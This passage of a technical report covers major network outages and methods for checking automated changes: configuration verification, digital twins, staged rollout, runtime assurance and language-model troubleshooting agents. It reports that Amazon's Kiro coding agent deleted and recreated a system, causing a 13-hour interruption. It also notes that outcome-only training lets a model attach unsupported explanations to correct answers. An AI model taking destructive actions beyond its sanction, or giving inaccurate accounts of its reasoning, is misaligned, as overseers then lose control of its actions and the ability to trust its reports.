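In O-RAN terms this is a direct conflict, because both copies changed the same record. Each copy followed its own rules and could have passed a test alone, like the handover functions that undid each other's work. Engineers had to repair the records by hand and finished at 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the failure.

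The outage continued after the repair because AWS's software for managing physical servers had lost contact with many of them and tried to reconnect to them all at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out and rejoined the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited incoming work and restarted parts of the system.

Later that morning, automatic health checks tested new machines before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines failed, dropped out of service and came back when they passed the next check. This extra work overloaded the health-check system, which then took more working capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic removal, and the connection errors stopped. The whole outage lasted about 14 and a half hours. AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix them.

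### An oversized file at Cloudflare

Cloudflare's machines sit between websites and their visitors, where they filter out attacks and speed up delivery. A machine-learning model judges whether each visitor is a person or a bot. On 18 November 2025 the software around this model brought down much of the company's network:

1. Engineers changed the access permissions in a database, which Cloudflare (2025) identified as the trigger.
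2. A program queried that database to build the "feature file", which lists the inputs the model uses. The query did not specify which database to read, as the news story *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size* explains, so under the new permissions it returned duplicate entries.
3. The duplicates doubled the size of the file.
4. Cloudflare's distribution system sent the file to machines around the world almost immediately, without trying it on a few of them first.
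5. The proxy software, which passes traffic between visitors and websites, had a limit of 200 features, according to *Cloudflare Incident* (2025). The new file exceeded the limit and the software crashed.
6. Visitors saw error pages instead of websites.

At first the errors came and went every five minutes, depending on whether the latest file was good or bad. Engineers suspected an attack. They then restored an earlier version of the file, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30 UTC, 3 hours and 10 minutes after the failures began. Cloudflare's later review puts the outage at about 2 hours and 10 minutes. Full recovery took until 17:06.

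A perfectly accurate classifier would have failed in the same way, and neither drift detection nor an audit for shortcuts would have found the fault. Cloudflare concluded in its later review, *Code Orange* (2025), that the proxy should have fallen back on a tested default file. Traffic would then have continued, and at worst bot detection would have lost some of its latest tuning.

Cloudflare already released new software in stages and automatically reversed the release if something went wrong, but it did not do this for configuration files. The same gap led to a second outage on 5 December 2025, when a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

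### The five outages compared

| Outage | Trigger | Missing or failed safeguard | How it spread | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers, telecom, 2022 | Staff deleted a route filter | No limit on routing data; no laboratory test | Routing data flooded the core within 15 minutes | About 26 hours; engineers had to travel to the routers |
| AT&T, telecom, 2024 | An employee added misconfigured equipment | No peer review | Other equipment passed on the error, then protect mode disconnected everyone | At least 12 hours; phones overloaded the registration systems |
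| Facebook, internet, 2021 | A maintenance command | Bug in the audit tool | The backbone went down and DNS servers withdrew their routes | About 6 hours; internal tools failed too |
| AWS, cloud, 2025 | Two copies of a program interfered | The check on a plan's age was out of date | Dependent services failed, then health checks removed working machines | About 14.5 hours; engineers repaired records by hand |
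| Cloudflare, internet, 2025 | A change to database permissions | No staged rollout; no safe default | The file reached machines worldwide almost immediately | About 3 hours for most traffic; engineers restored an earlier file |

Four of the five outages began with a change or command during ordinary work. In all five, the damage spread automatically, faster than a person could have stepped in, and recovery depended on people, a pattern that is hidden when the outages are sorted into human and automated ones. At Rogers, Facebook and Cloudflare, people were slower to restore service because the failure had also cut off some of their tools. An operator that automates its routine work still needs engineers who can reach and repair the network without that automation.

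Mechanisms designed to protect the service made three of the outages larger. AT&T's protect mode, Facebook's route withdrawal and AWS's health checks all disconnect something that looks faulty. This works for an isolated fault but is dangerous when it disconnects most of the network at once. AWS has responded by limiting how much capacity a load balancer, which spreads traffic over many machines, can remove when health checks fail. AT&T's protect mode may have prevented something worse, but the FCC did not estimate what would have happened without it.

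A limit also needs a safe response when something exceeds it. Rogers' routers ran out of memory because the company had set no limit on routing data. Cloudflare's software did limit features, but it crashed when it reached that limit. Staged rollouts, automatic reversal and tested defaults address several of these failures, and operators can apply them to changes made by people or software.

### Suspected AI outages in 2026

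Published findings on two large outages in November 2026 point to causes other than AI, which had been suspected in both. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises both outages. Microsoft's email and workplace services failed on 12 November because of a software defect that had gone unnoticed in its gateway servers since July. A routine transfer of traffic increased the load while about 14% of server capacity was already unavailable. If the load was spread evenly, each remaining server had to carry 16% more than usual even before the transfer. As servers failed, their traffic moved to the others, until more than 80% of the servers had stopped responding. Recovery took over 24 hours.

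The next day, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flight departures nationwide. Its older telecom equipment had become unstable after receiving about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two suspected sites. Microsoft said AI agents were not involved, and the head of the FAA said there was no evidence of an AI cause. Both statements were preliminary, and the FAA was still looking for the root cause. t3n's *Weitreichende Systemausfälle* (2026) relays a report that AI may have played an indirect role in the recent wave of outages, but the report relies on three anonymous sources and does not document AI as a cause.

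An AI agent was involved in a smaller outage at AWS in December 2025, though accounts of its role differ. According to The Decoder, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, deleted and recreated a system, causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blames "misconfigured access controls" and says the interruption affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one region. The engineer involved had broader permissions than expected and, according to the Financial Times article *Tech giant blames 'user error, not AI error' for incident in December*, did not need a second person's approval.

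These explanations are compatible. Excessive permissions made the deletion possible, but they don't explain why it happened. Amazon is right that a person or any other tool could have caused the same problem, but that doesn't show how often agents do so compared with people. Amazon now requires peer review for access to live systems, the same kind of check that AT&T's staff skipped.

### What five outages can establish

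The five outages show that an audit tool can miss a disastrous command and that redundant copies of a program can disable the service they were meant to protect. A single failure of this kind is reason enough to test a safeguard. But these outages can't show how often such failures happen, or whether automation makes outages rarer overall.

The selection is also uneven. AWS commits to publishing accounts only of failures with broad and significant impact, so outages that automation contained early rarely appear. The companies themselves wrote the accounts of the three internet and cloud outages. The split between human error at telecom operators and automation failures at internet companies comes partly from the choice of cases. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), for example, describes how an employee entered one part of a command incorrectly and removed too many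 servers.

A fair comparison would also need the number of changes that went well. Suppose people make 10,000 changes in a year and software makes a million, and each causes five outages. The software's outage rate per change is then a hundred times lower. Comparing rates could still mislead if people handled the harder changes, or if the software's outages were much larger. US operators report outages to the FCC, including those that last at least 30 minutes and could affect 900,000 user-minutes of calls, equivalent to 30,000 users for half an hour. But the FCC presumes these reports confidential, so outside researchers can't use them to make the comparison.

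In MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026), an official at the US cybersecurity agency compared one week in November 2026 with the previous 52 weeks and found outages up only "a little bit". That makes a sudden surge unlikely, but the total doesn't separate outages by cause.

None of the five outages started with a wrong prediction or decision by a learned model. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because the accounts don't describe any learned model that could change routes or disconnect users. Xona Partners advised Rogers to keep auditing its new automation tools, because errors in the tools or poor data could cause an outage.

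## Checking a change before and after it reaches the network

Many of the methods in the previous sections are meant to make the model itself reliable by retraining it, auditing it or proving properties of it. None can rule out a bad decision across a whole network, because solvers can handle only small neural controllers and audits find only some of the shortcuts. The survey *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, September 2026) says it may be unrealistic to expect highly adaptive models to be completely predictable. On this view, trust should rest on separate checks of what a model proposes and of what happens afterwards. These checks work whether a person or a model wrote the change.

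To illustrate each check, suppose a learned energy-saving controller proposes a change for 20,000 lightly used cells, each of which transmits on two carriers (blocks of spectrum). The controller would switch off the second carrier between 1 and 5 a.m. It would also send the region's traffic through a new router that uses less power than the old one.

### Proving what a routing change will do

Configuration verification is the strictest check available before a change. Software computes what every router would do after the change and compares that with what the operator intended. This suits the routing half of the proposal because routers choose paths by explicit rules.

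The main industrial example is Hoyan, which the Chinese cloud company Alibaba uses on the private network between its data centres. *Accuracy, Scalability, Coverage* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes it as the first reported large-scale deployment of configuration verification on a global network of this kind. Misconfiguration had been causing 56% of the network's incidents. According to an early account from Alibaba, there were around 1,000 updates a month, and each router had about 1,000 lines of configuration.

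Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *New Evolution of Hoyan*, describe how a check works today:

1. Collect the configuration of every router, the map of links, the routes that enter from other networks, and records of current traffic.
2. Apply the planned commands to this copy of the network.
3. Let each simulated router choose its best route to every destination and pass it on to its neighbours, as far as its filters allow. Repeat until no routing table changes.
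4. Send the recorded traffic through the finished tables and add up the load on each link.
5. Compare the tables, paths and loads with the operator's stated intent. If something doesn't match, show the routes or paths that break the rule.

| Property the software can prove | Rule for the proposed change |
|---|---|
| Reachability | The region can still reach every destination |
| Route change | Wherever the next stop was the old router, it is now the new one |
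| No side effects | All other routes stay the same |
| Load | No link exceeds 80% of its capacity |
| Fault tolerance | The first rule still holds if any two links fail |

Alibaba's Hoyan at first checked mainly reachability. Alibaba began adding traffic load checks in 2020, and in 2024 it added a language in which operators can state how certain routes should change and require all others to stay the same. *Reasoning about Network Traffic Load Property at Production Scale* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2024) presents its load checker as the first reported system of its kind on a live network.

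These proofs apply to the simulated network and cover every router and destination in it, whereas a test covers only the cases someone tries. Proving fault tolerance, for example, takes special methods because a network with 1,000 links has 499,500 possible pairs of failed links, too many to simulate one by one for every change.

One risk that Hoyan caught closely resembles the proposed routing change. Operators wanted to move traffic from a router in Alibaba's old network to one in its new network. Two edge routers each had a filter that was supposed to contain two rules, one blocking all routes from the new router and another, further down, allowing the route in question. The operators planned to delete the blocking rule, but one edge router was missing the second rule. This had done no harm while the first rule blocked everything, and an engineer who reviewed only the planned commands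 would not have noticed it. After the change, this edge router would still have rejected the new route and sent its traffic to the old router. The old router would have passed it to the other edge router, overloading the link between them.

### Hoyan's results

The network Hoyan checks grew from hundreds of routers in 2017 to more than 2,000 in 2024, with millions of destinations and billions of traffic flows. Yuan and colleagues split the simulation across many servers, which made it five times faster and brought a check down to minutes. Engineers manually submit tens of requests for checks a week for high-risk changes. Automated systems submit hundreds more for low-risk changes, which then run without an engineer, a process already close to what an autonomous network would need.

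Hoyan finds on the order of ten risky changes a year. In 2024, 37.5% of them came from incorrect commands, 34.4% from flaws in the plan, 15.6% from existing misconfigurations like the missing rule, and 6.3% from failed routers or links. (Alibaba withholds the count, but these percentages would fit 32 cases.)

Alibaba reports that misconfiguration now causes 5% of incidents, down from 56%. Growth in other kinds of incidents can hardly explain a drop this large. If there were once 100 incidents, 56 of them from misconfiguration, and the other 44 grew tenfold to 440, a 5% share would still mean only about 23 misconfiguration incidents, less than half as many as before. Alibaba also changed its equipment and procedures over those years, so the figure doesn't show how much of the drop is due to Hoyan. The remaining misconfiguration incidents come from settings Hoyan doesn't cover, such as the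 maximum packet size.

### Incomplete rules and wrong inputs

Critics of verification object that a proof covers only the rules someone wrote down. One case with Hoyan supports this objection. An operator correctly described what a change should do but left out the rule that everything else should stay the same. The plan passed Hoyan's checks, but other routes changed unexpectedly and the operator had to roll the change back.

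The rule that other routes should stay the same answers much of the objection, because it catches side effects that nobody foresaw. In another case, an operator wanted to move a list of addresses to a different internet provider but typed "ip-prefix" instead of "ipv6-prefix". On that vendor's routers, the mistake applied the change to every address of the newer IPv6 type. The listed addresses passed their check, but the simulation also showed overloaded links. When the operator added the rule, Hoyan found the error. Alibaba now adds it by default.

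A configuration can also satisfy a rule and still cause harm. In an example from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a rule forbids announcing a certain block of 65,536 private addresses to outsiders. A filter that blocks a range 256 times as large passes the check but suppresses legitimate routes. The researchers propose that verification software also show which parts of a configuration the rule requires.

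Wrong inputs are harder to deal with. Every day Hoyan compares its simulation of the current network with measurements from the real one, and engineers trace the differences. These are the causes they found between September 2022 and March 2023:

| Source of the error | Share of issues |
|---|---|
| Monitoring data: missing routes, outdated maps, wrong traffic volumes | 54% |
| Preparation of the inputs, including misread configurations | 19% |
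| The simulation itself, including differences between vendors | 19% |
| Unknown | 8% |

Over half the errors came from telemetry, so a better simulator would not have removed them. Differences between vendors are also hard to eliminate. For example, one vendor's routers assign certain tunnels a routing metric of zero and others do not, so the same configuration sends traffic along different paths. Yuan and colleagues list 16 such differences that they had to discover and add to the simulator.

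Vendors' promises to prevent outages also depend on accurate data about the network. In TechRadar's *Every other industry running mission critical infrastructure solved this problem years ago*, a co-founder of the software company Forward defends the company's aim of preventing 100% of outages caused by configuration errors, but adds that "a proof is only as good as its inputs". Forward takes a fresh snapshot of the network before a change, which helps with outdated data but not with data that the equipment reports incorrectly. *CrossCheck* (2026) addresses this problem by validating the inputs of the systems that control wide-area networks.

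When a check fails, someone still has to find the faulty line in the configuration. At Alibaba this work is manual and sometimes delays a change for days. *Diagnosing and Repairing Distributed Routing Configurations Using Selective Symbolic Simulation* (Yang, Han and colleagues) presents software that locates and repairs the error as well as detecting it. An operator would need to verify the repair like any other change.

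### Digital twins

Verification can show which links the region's traffic will take, but not how long packets will wait in queues or whether users will notice when a carrier is switched off. To answer such questions, engineers use a digital twin, a model of a particular network that they keep up to date and can test changes on before applying them to the network.

The most accurate way to check a change beforehand is to simulate every packet, but this is slow. *RouteNet-Fermi* (Ferriol-Galmés, Paillisse and colleagues, 2022) reports that simulating a network of 300 nodes (routers or switches) took about 8 hours, and that simulating 4 billion events took more than 11 hours, or about 100,000 events a second. A single busy 10 Gbit/s link produces about 820,000 events a second, so simulating one second of its traffic takes roughly eight seconds. An operator can't do this for every change proposed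 by a controller that acts each hour.

RouteNet-Fermi, developed at a Barcelona university with co-authors from Huawei, learns to predict the result instead. It is a graph neural network, meaning that its internal structure follows the map of the network it is given. The delay of each flow depends on the queues it passes through, and each queue depends on all the flows that pass through it. The model therefore stores 32 numbers for every flow, queue and link, and updates them from one another eight times. It then estimates how many bits are waiting ahead of a flow's packets at each link and calculates

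delay at a link = (bits waiting + packet size) / link capacity

A 12,000-bit packet that arrives at a 1 Gbit/s link with 64,000 bits already waiting takes 76 microseconds to get through. The delay of the whole path is the sum of the delays at its links. The neural network predicts only the number of waiting bits, which always lies between zero and the queue's capacity. This helps on large networks, where total delays can be longer than any in the training data.

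| Test of RouteNet-Fermi | Average error in delay |
|---|---|
| Simulated networks of 50 to 300 nodes, after training on 5 to 10 nodes | 6.2% overall, about 8% at 300 nodes |
| Laboratory network of up to 8 Huawei routers, after training on the same laboratory | 11.0% |
| Real traffic patterns on four real network maps | 5.7% |

It took 48 milliseconds for 10 nodes and about 0.6 seconds for 110. Designs that ignore the map do much worse after a change. An ordinary neural network's error rose from 12% to 1,150% when the routing differed from the training data.

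An 8% error in predicted delay can still matter near a limit. If the true delay after a change would be 50 milliseconds, a prediction 8% too low gives 46, so the change passes the check even though it breaks a 48-millisecond guarantee. The 8% is an average, so the error is larger on some paths.

### Twins on unfamiliar networks

An earlier version, *RouteNet* (2019), had predicted delays well on a 17-node network that was not in its training data. According to the paper, this suggested that operators could use such models on networks they had not been trained on. Later work narrowed that claim. According to *M3Net* (2025), a related model called TwinNet does not work well with new routing, longer paths or faster links. RouteNet-Fermi handles larger networks, but Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot generalise to types of traffic absent from its training data.

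Moving from simulation to real equipment is also difficult. In *Bridging the Gap Between Simulated and Real Network Data Using Transfer Learning*, Güemes-Palau, Ferriol-Galmés and colleagues (2025) trained a version of RouteNet-Fermi only on simulations and tested it on real routers. For one type of traffic, its error was 10 times that of a model trained on a small amount of real data, and for another it was 18 times. Further training on the same real data reduced its error to 12% and 20% of the error of the model trained on real data alone. Simulation was therefore useful as a first step but unreliable by itself. The test was small, with four and five real scenarios on a fixed layout of five routers, so the ratios could easily differ elsewhere.

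This supports the most serious objection to twins, which is that they are wrong where it matters. Operators need a prediction most for changes and failures they have rarely seen, and those are the cases with the least data. Ding, Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Composable Network Digital Twins*, tested this by altering one part of a network after training. They measured accuracy as

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

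A perfect twin scores 1, and always guessing the average delay scores 0. They compared a model of the whole network with one assembled from reusable models of small parts, such as rings and stars. Three standard queueing formulas supplied the "true" delays:

| Queueing formula | Whole-network twin, before and after the change | Assembled twin, before and after the change |
|---|---|---|
| M/M/1 | 0.996, then −1.06 | 0.985, then 0.982 |
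| Kingman | 0.978, then 0.04 | 0.967, then 0.973 |
| Network calculus | 0.983, then −0.63 | 0.981, then 0.981 |

The whole-network twin was slightly more accurate before the network was altered, but afterward it scored −1.06, which means its squared errors were about twice as large as those from guessing the average. Retraining on 1,000 examples from the altered network raised its score to at least 0.95, but an operator has no such examples before making the change.

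The assembled twin answers the objection well, within limits. Ding and colleagues chose changes that the known parts could still represent. When both the arrangement and the size of the parts were new, the twin's score fell to between 0.76 and 0.93. The formulas are also much tidier than real traffic.

Another approach is to use the digital twin's past errors to set a safety margin around its predictions, as conformal prediction does. This margin is least reliable for changes unlike those the twin has predicted before.

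A third approach is to run the real control software on a copy of the network. *MirrorNet* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Tencent, another Chinese internet company, has used to do this for over two years. The system records the state of the network every second, so engineers can replay an incident. In one incident, a damaged link kept losing 100 Gbit/s of traffic, apparently because other links had no room for it. The replay showed that they did have room, and that a bug in the traffic-planning software had hidden it. A learned predictor trained on normal operation would probably have missed this, because it doesn't contain the faulty software.

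For the cells in the example, the twin must also cover radio. Most twins of mobile networks rely on simulators that engineers update by hand, according to *oneTwin* (2026). The paper's learned twin updates in about a second. Compared with earlier methods, it reduced the gap between the twin and reality by 36% on familiar data and 58% on unfamiliar data.

Huawei now includes a twin in its product design. Gadget's *MWC 2026* (2026) reports that the framework Huawei presented in March 2026 combines data from the radio, transport and core domains into one model for analysing changes before software applies them. *Trusted Autonomous Intervention* (Baldock, 2026), a contributed article that promotes the project, reports that the Indonesian operator IOH and Huawei won a TM Forum award in November for combining a twin with AI agents to validate actions before execution. An award is weak evidence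 of accuracy, so an operator considering such a twin should ask for its error on changes it had not seen in training, measured on a live network.

### Staged rollout and the rule of three

Even if a proposed change passes verification and the digital twin predicts no trouble, the operator can still limit the damage from a mistake by applying the change to a few cells first. The operator needs to include more cells to rule out rarer failures.

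If each cell fails with probability *p*, then *n* cells all succeed with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% sure that the failure rate is below *p*, the operator needs enough successes that this probability drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*

To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 cells will fail, the operator needs to try the change on about 3,000 cells without a failure. This estimate uses the rule of three, so called because −ln 0.05 is about 3.

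| Cells changed without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures this would mean among the rest of the 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 12,600 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 1,900 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 200 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 17 |

If one of the cells does fail, the operator needs about 4,700 instead of 3,000 for the same assurance.

The calculation assumes that the cells are a random sample and fail independently. Operators often start with quiet rural sites because mistakes there do less harm, but results from 3,000 quiet sites are weak evidence of how a change will perform in a city centre. The cells also have to run long enough for a failure to appear. A change that applies only at night needs to be tested over several nights, including a weekend.

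Tencent's network is divided into parallel "planes" that each carry part of the traffic, so that engineers can update one at a time. Miao and colleagues describe a procedure for taking a plane out of service that worked on three planes and then caused packet loss on the fourth, where a configuration bug made one router forward traffic differently. By the formula above, three successes would rule out only failure rates over 63%, even if the planes were alike. In fact the planes differ, and traffic between the same two places can be dozens of times heavier on one than on another. Tencent now tries changes on copies of all the planes first.

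A staged rollout can also miss failures that appear only at full scale. When a few cells switch off a carrier, their neighbours take over the users. If all 20,000 cells do it, the neighbours have less capacity too. The routing half of the proposal can't be rolled out cell by cell. At Rogers, a change to one group of routers flooded the core, and checking base stations would not have revealed that risk beforehand. The operator depends more on advance verification for such shared equipment.

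### Changes that nobody can undo

Automatic rollback makes a staged rollout safer. Before changing each batch of cells, the software saves their settings. Afterwards it compares dropped calls in those cells with dropped calls in similar unchanged cells, and restores the saved settings if the difference exceeds a limit. It uses unchanged cells for comparison because a festival or a storm can raise dropped calls in both groups.

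Rolling back a faulty change doesn't always restore the network. AT&T's outage continued for hours after engineers had reversed the change, because the returning phones overloaded the registration systems. A rollback command also can't reach the equipment if the change has cut the connection to it, and a rollback can't help emergency calls that have already failed.

Reversing a change may not restore the earlier state, because other software may have adapted in the meantime. Suppose a coverage controller raises the power of the neighbouring cells after a carrier is switched off. Switching the carrier back on then creates a combination of settings nobody has tested, with more interference than before. Belter and Głąbowski also mention that moving a running service to another location may need a compensating action instead of a simple reversal. They recommend storing the previous state and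 a way to undo each action, and working out before execution which actions are hard to reverse. Those actions should get stricter checks first, and perhaps a person's approval.

The software needs to detect a problem soon enough for rollback to help. Alibaba's operators found that Hoyan could help with this, though they hadn't planned to use it that way. After a change, they rerun Hoyan's simulation and compare it with the live network. A mismatch can reveal a fault in a vendor's new equipment, and because the simulation takes only minutes, they can still roll back in time.

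### Runtime assurance

After the rollout, the controller keeps making decisions every night, in conditions that earlier checks did not cover. Runtime assurance adds a separate, simpler mechanism that monitors the controller and overrides it when the network leaves safe limits. The idea comes from the Simplex architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a basic one that can take over. Researchers later applied it to neural networks, using a fallback controller they could verify.

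It has four parts, shown here for one cell of the energy-saving scheme:

- **Monitor:** software reads the load on the remaining carrier every minute.
- **Safe limit:** the load must not exceed 90%.
- **Switching rule:** the fallback takes over early enough to keep the load within the limit.
- **Fallback:** a fixed rule switches the second carrier back on.

The switching rule has to allow for delay. Suppose the load can rise by at most 5 percentage points a minute and the carrier takes 2 minutes to start:

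switching point = limit − fastest rise × (time between readings + time to start) = 90 − 5 × (1 + 2) = 75%

If the rule switched on the second carrier only at 90%, the load could reach 105% of capacity before the carrier was ready. Switching at 75% saves less energy because the fallback sometimes takes over when the load would have levelled off at 80%. The rule also needs a lower threshold for returning control, such as 50% for half an hour, so that the carrier doesn't switch on and off repeatedly.

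This protection does not depend on how the learned controller works, so it would still hold if an operator replaced the controller with another model. But the estimate of the fastest rise in load has to be correct. If a stadium empties and the load rises faster than estimated, say by 10 points a minute, the fallback starts too late. The fallback itself must also be safe, which is easy to ensure for a spare carrier and much harder for a backbone route.

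This mechanism takes over control, whereas a shield inside reinforcement learning blocks individual actions. It resembles the fallback for radio models in phones, but it has to protect equipment that many controllers share.

### The layer that the 2026 survey finds missing

Belter and Głąbowski's survey is mainly about how many different controllers can share a network. They review closed-loop automation, Open RAN controllers, digital twins, software that coordinates several domains, AI agents, trustworthy AI and runtime assurance. They conclude that each covers part of the problem, but none provides a general way to keep the controllers' decisions compatible as the network changes. For instance, a digital twin can predict the effect of an action but doesn't show whether it should be allowed under current conditions.

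They propose a runtime assurance layer between all the controllers and the network. Each decision would reach this layer as three items: the action, the assumptions under which it is acceptable, and the resources and other controllers it depends on. The layer would treat a decision as valid at a given time only if

- the current state of the network satisfies the assumptions, and
- the dependencies have not changed beyond an acceptable amount.

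Their main example is similar to the energy-saving scheme. The times here are added for illustration:

| Time | Event | Status of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 00:50 | The energy controller decides to switch off a carrier, assuming low traffic and no other need for it | Valid |
| 00:55 | Another controller forecasts a rise in traffic and asks for more capacity | No longer valid |
| 01:00 | The carrier is due to go off | The layer reduces its power instead |

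The decision became wrong in the ten minutes between approval and execution, though neither controller made a mistake. A similar gap contributed to the AWS outage of October 2025, when a program relied on an outdated check. Repeating the check immediately before execution would have narrowed that gap.

The layer could accept a decision, modify it as in the table, delay it, reject it or roll back an action already taken. The choice would depend on which controller has priority, how serious the harm could be, whether the action is reversible and how much time is left. Priority would reflect the current task, so keeping a service running would normally outrank saving energy.

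A neural network doesn't output the assumptions behind its decisions, so Belter and Głąbowski suggest collecting them from the operator's rules, a record of network conditions at the time of the decision, explanation tools and past results. Where information is missing, the layer would treat the decision as valid only while the recorded conditions stay the same. This is cautious, but traffic in a live network changes constantly, so the layer could reject almost everything unless engineers specify which changes matter.

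The proposal offers a design and a formal model but leaves measurements to later experiments. It also brings back a problem from self-organising networks, where Bandh doubted that anyone could maintain the knowledge built into a central coordinator. The new layer would need less of this knowledge because it tracks dependencies and doesn't have to predict the full effect of every action. But someone has to update those dependencies when a vendor adds or retrains a controller. The layer would miss an unlisted dependency, just as today's conflict detectors miss an unmapped link between applications.

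### Time for the check

A monitor that approves each action also slows it down. Belter and Głąbowski express the limit as

time to decide + time to check + time to carry out ≤ time allowed for the whole loop

Suppose an xApp in Open RAN has a 100-millisecond loop. If the decision takes 60 milliseconds and carrying it out takes 20, that leaves 20 milliseconds for the check. Comparing every pair of controllers also takes longer as the number of controllers grows. With 50 controllers, there are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs.

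The proposed solution is to split the checks by speed. Simple comparisons with known limits would run before each action, while slower analysis would run in parallel and update the limits for later decisions. A map of dependencies would also let the software skip controllers that share nothing. This should work for the energy-saving scheme, where decisions can wait for minutes. In the fastest loops, there may be time to check only a few fixed limits, so a harmful combination of permitted actions could take effect before the slower analysis finds it.

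If time runs out, the layer would reject the lower-priority action and let the other proceed. This keeps the loop running but allows an action that hasn't been fully checked. If that action is hard to reverse, keeping the current settings would be safer.

### Fallbacks that nobody uses

A fallback can stop working without anyone noticing. The fixed rule for the second carrier may refer to a setting that a software update has renamed, or depend on a neighbouring cell that the operator has since removed. The better the learned controller performs, the less often the fallback runs, so such faults stay hidden longer and engineers lose practice.

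The remedy is to use the fallback regularly. The operator could hand 100 randomly chosen cells to the fixed rule each week, at quiet times and with engineers watching. After 30 weeks without a failure, it would have 3,000 successful switches, enough by the rule of three to be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 fail. The network saves less energy during these drills, and the early results become weaker evidence if the software changes during the 30 weeks, so the operator should repeat at least some drills after every major update.

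Small drills don't test what happens when all 20,000 cells need the fallback at once, perhaps because a faulty update has reached every controller. Thousands of radio carriers would start together, and large numbers of phones would move between them. The operator can test part of this on a digital twin and bring the cells back in groups, as Rogers did with its customers' phones in 2022.

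## Language-model agents in network operations

Some of the network changes that need checking now come from language models. Operators first used these models to answer engineers' questions, and early tests measured how well the models answered. One such test, TeleQnA (2023), has 10,000 multiple-choice questions on telecom standards and research. GPT-4 scored below 75% on it (GSMA, 2025), and GPT-5 later reached 82.5% (Middle East AI News, *Khalifa University announces new telecom AI model benchmarks*).

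Answering questions about networks and helping to repair them turned out to be fairly separate skills for a model. In the GSMA's *Open Telco Leaderboard Dataset*, from January 2026, OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b answered 78% of a sample of TeleQnA questions correctly but solved only 38% of the troubleshooting problems.

An agent connects a language model to tools, which are programs that fetch alarms, look up settings, run tests or change the configuration. The model picks a tool, reads the result and picks the next one until it has finished the task. Ericsson's white paper *Trustworthy AI for Telecom Systems* (June 2026) explains that each tool comes with a description in ordinary language, so the model can combine tools for a job that nobody programmed in advance. For the same reason, engineers can't test every sequence of steps an agent might take.

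### One fault, step by step

*Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks* (Sana, Piovesan and colleagues, 2025) includes a worked diagnosis by a language model that the researchers, mostly at Huawei, had trained. The fault comes from a simulated drive test, in which a phone in a moving car records its connection every second. The model received all the data at once and stopped after naming the cause. This report adds the tool calls and the last two steps below to show how an agent might handle the same fault on a live network.

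1. **Read the alarm.** A phone's download speed has fallen from 600 to 0.14 Mbit/s within a second. The phone is connected to cell 919.
2. **Query tools.** The agent fetches the phone's measurements and the settings of nearby cells. A few seconds after the drop, the phone moved to neighbouring cell 737, and its speed climbed above 1,000 Mbit/s.
3. **Form a hypothesis.** The model works through eight possible causes. It rules out driving speed, because the car never exceeded 34 km/h, and distance, because the antenna was less than 100 metres away. It also rules out frequent handovers, because there was only one. It concludes that the phone should have moved to cell 737 earlier.
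4. **Propose a command.** Lower the offset for the pair 919–737 from 0 to −2 dB, so that phones leave cell 919 sooner.
5. **Verify.** Before the change, software checks that the new value is within the operator's limits and that cell 737 has room. Afterwards it compares download speeds, dropped calls and ping-pong handovers with the earlier figures, and restores the old value if they got worse.

The model's diagnosis reads well, but the data don't support its explanation, which is "weak coverage" from cell 919. At the worst moment, the phone received cell 919 at −78 dBm (closer to zero is stronger), a stronger signal than the −85 dBm at which cell 737 later delivered 1,000 Mbit/s. Cell 919's signal was also slightly cleaner, and the cell gave the phone nearly as much spectrum as cell 737 did. An engineer would suspect a fault in cell 919 itself, which is not among the eight options.

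If that suspicion were right, the command in step 4 would move phones away from the broken cell and their data speeds would rise. The check in step 5 would then pass even though the fault remained. This may only be a quirk of the simulator, but real networks also have faults that aren't on an agent's list.

### Troubleshooting benchmarks

The example comes from TeleLogs, a public set of such problems that Sana and colleagues built from simulations based on real engineering parameters. In every problem, the download speed has dropped below 600 Mbit/s and the model has to choose one of eight causes, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. This table shows the percentage of correct answers. For the second column, each model answered each problem four times, and its most frequent answer counted. For the third, the team changed superficial features of the problems, such as the numbering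 of the causes and the order of the tables.

| Model | One attempt | Most frequent of four | One attempt, reshuffled problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, a general model | 12.1% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3 32B, a general reasoning model | 33.8% | 37.0% | 31.4% |
| Small model trained on TeleLogs (1.5B) | 87.6% | 87.7% | 75.9% |
| Large model trained on TeleLogs (32B) | 95.9% | 96.2% | 93.2% |

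The team trained the specialised models in two stages. It first trained them to imitate short solutions written by other language models, keeping only solutions with the right cause. It then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right cause and 0 otherwise. Neither stage checks the reasoning, so a model can learn to pick the right cause and attach a doubtful explanation, as in the case of cell 919.

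The small model lost 12 points on the reshuffled problems, so part of its score came from features unrelated to the network. The large model lost less than 3. Sana and colleagues compared their models only with other language models. A short conventional program could check several of the causes, because they have explicit limits, such as a car speed above 40 km/h or a distance over 1 km. Without a comparison to such a program or a decision tree, it is hard to tell how much of the 96% needs a language model.

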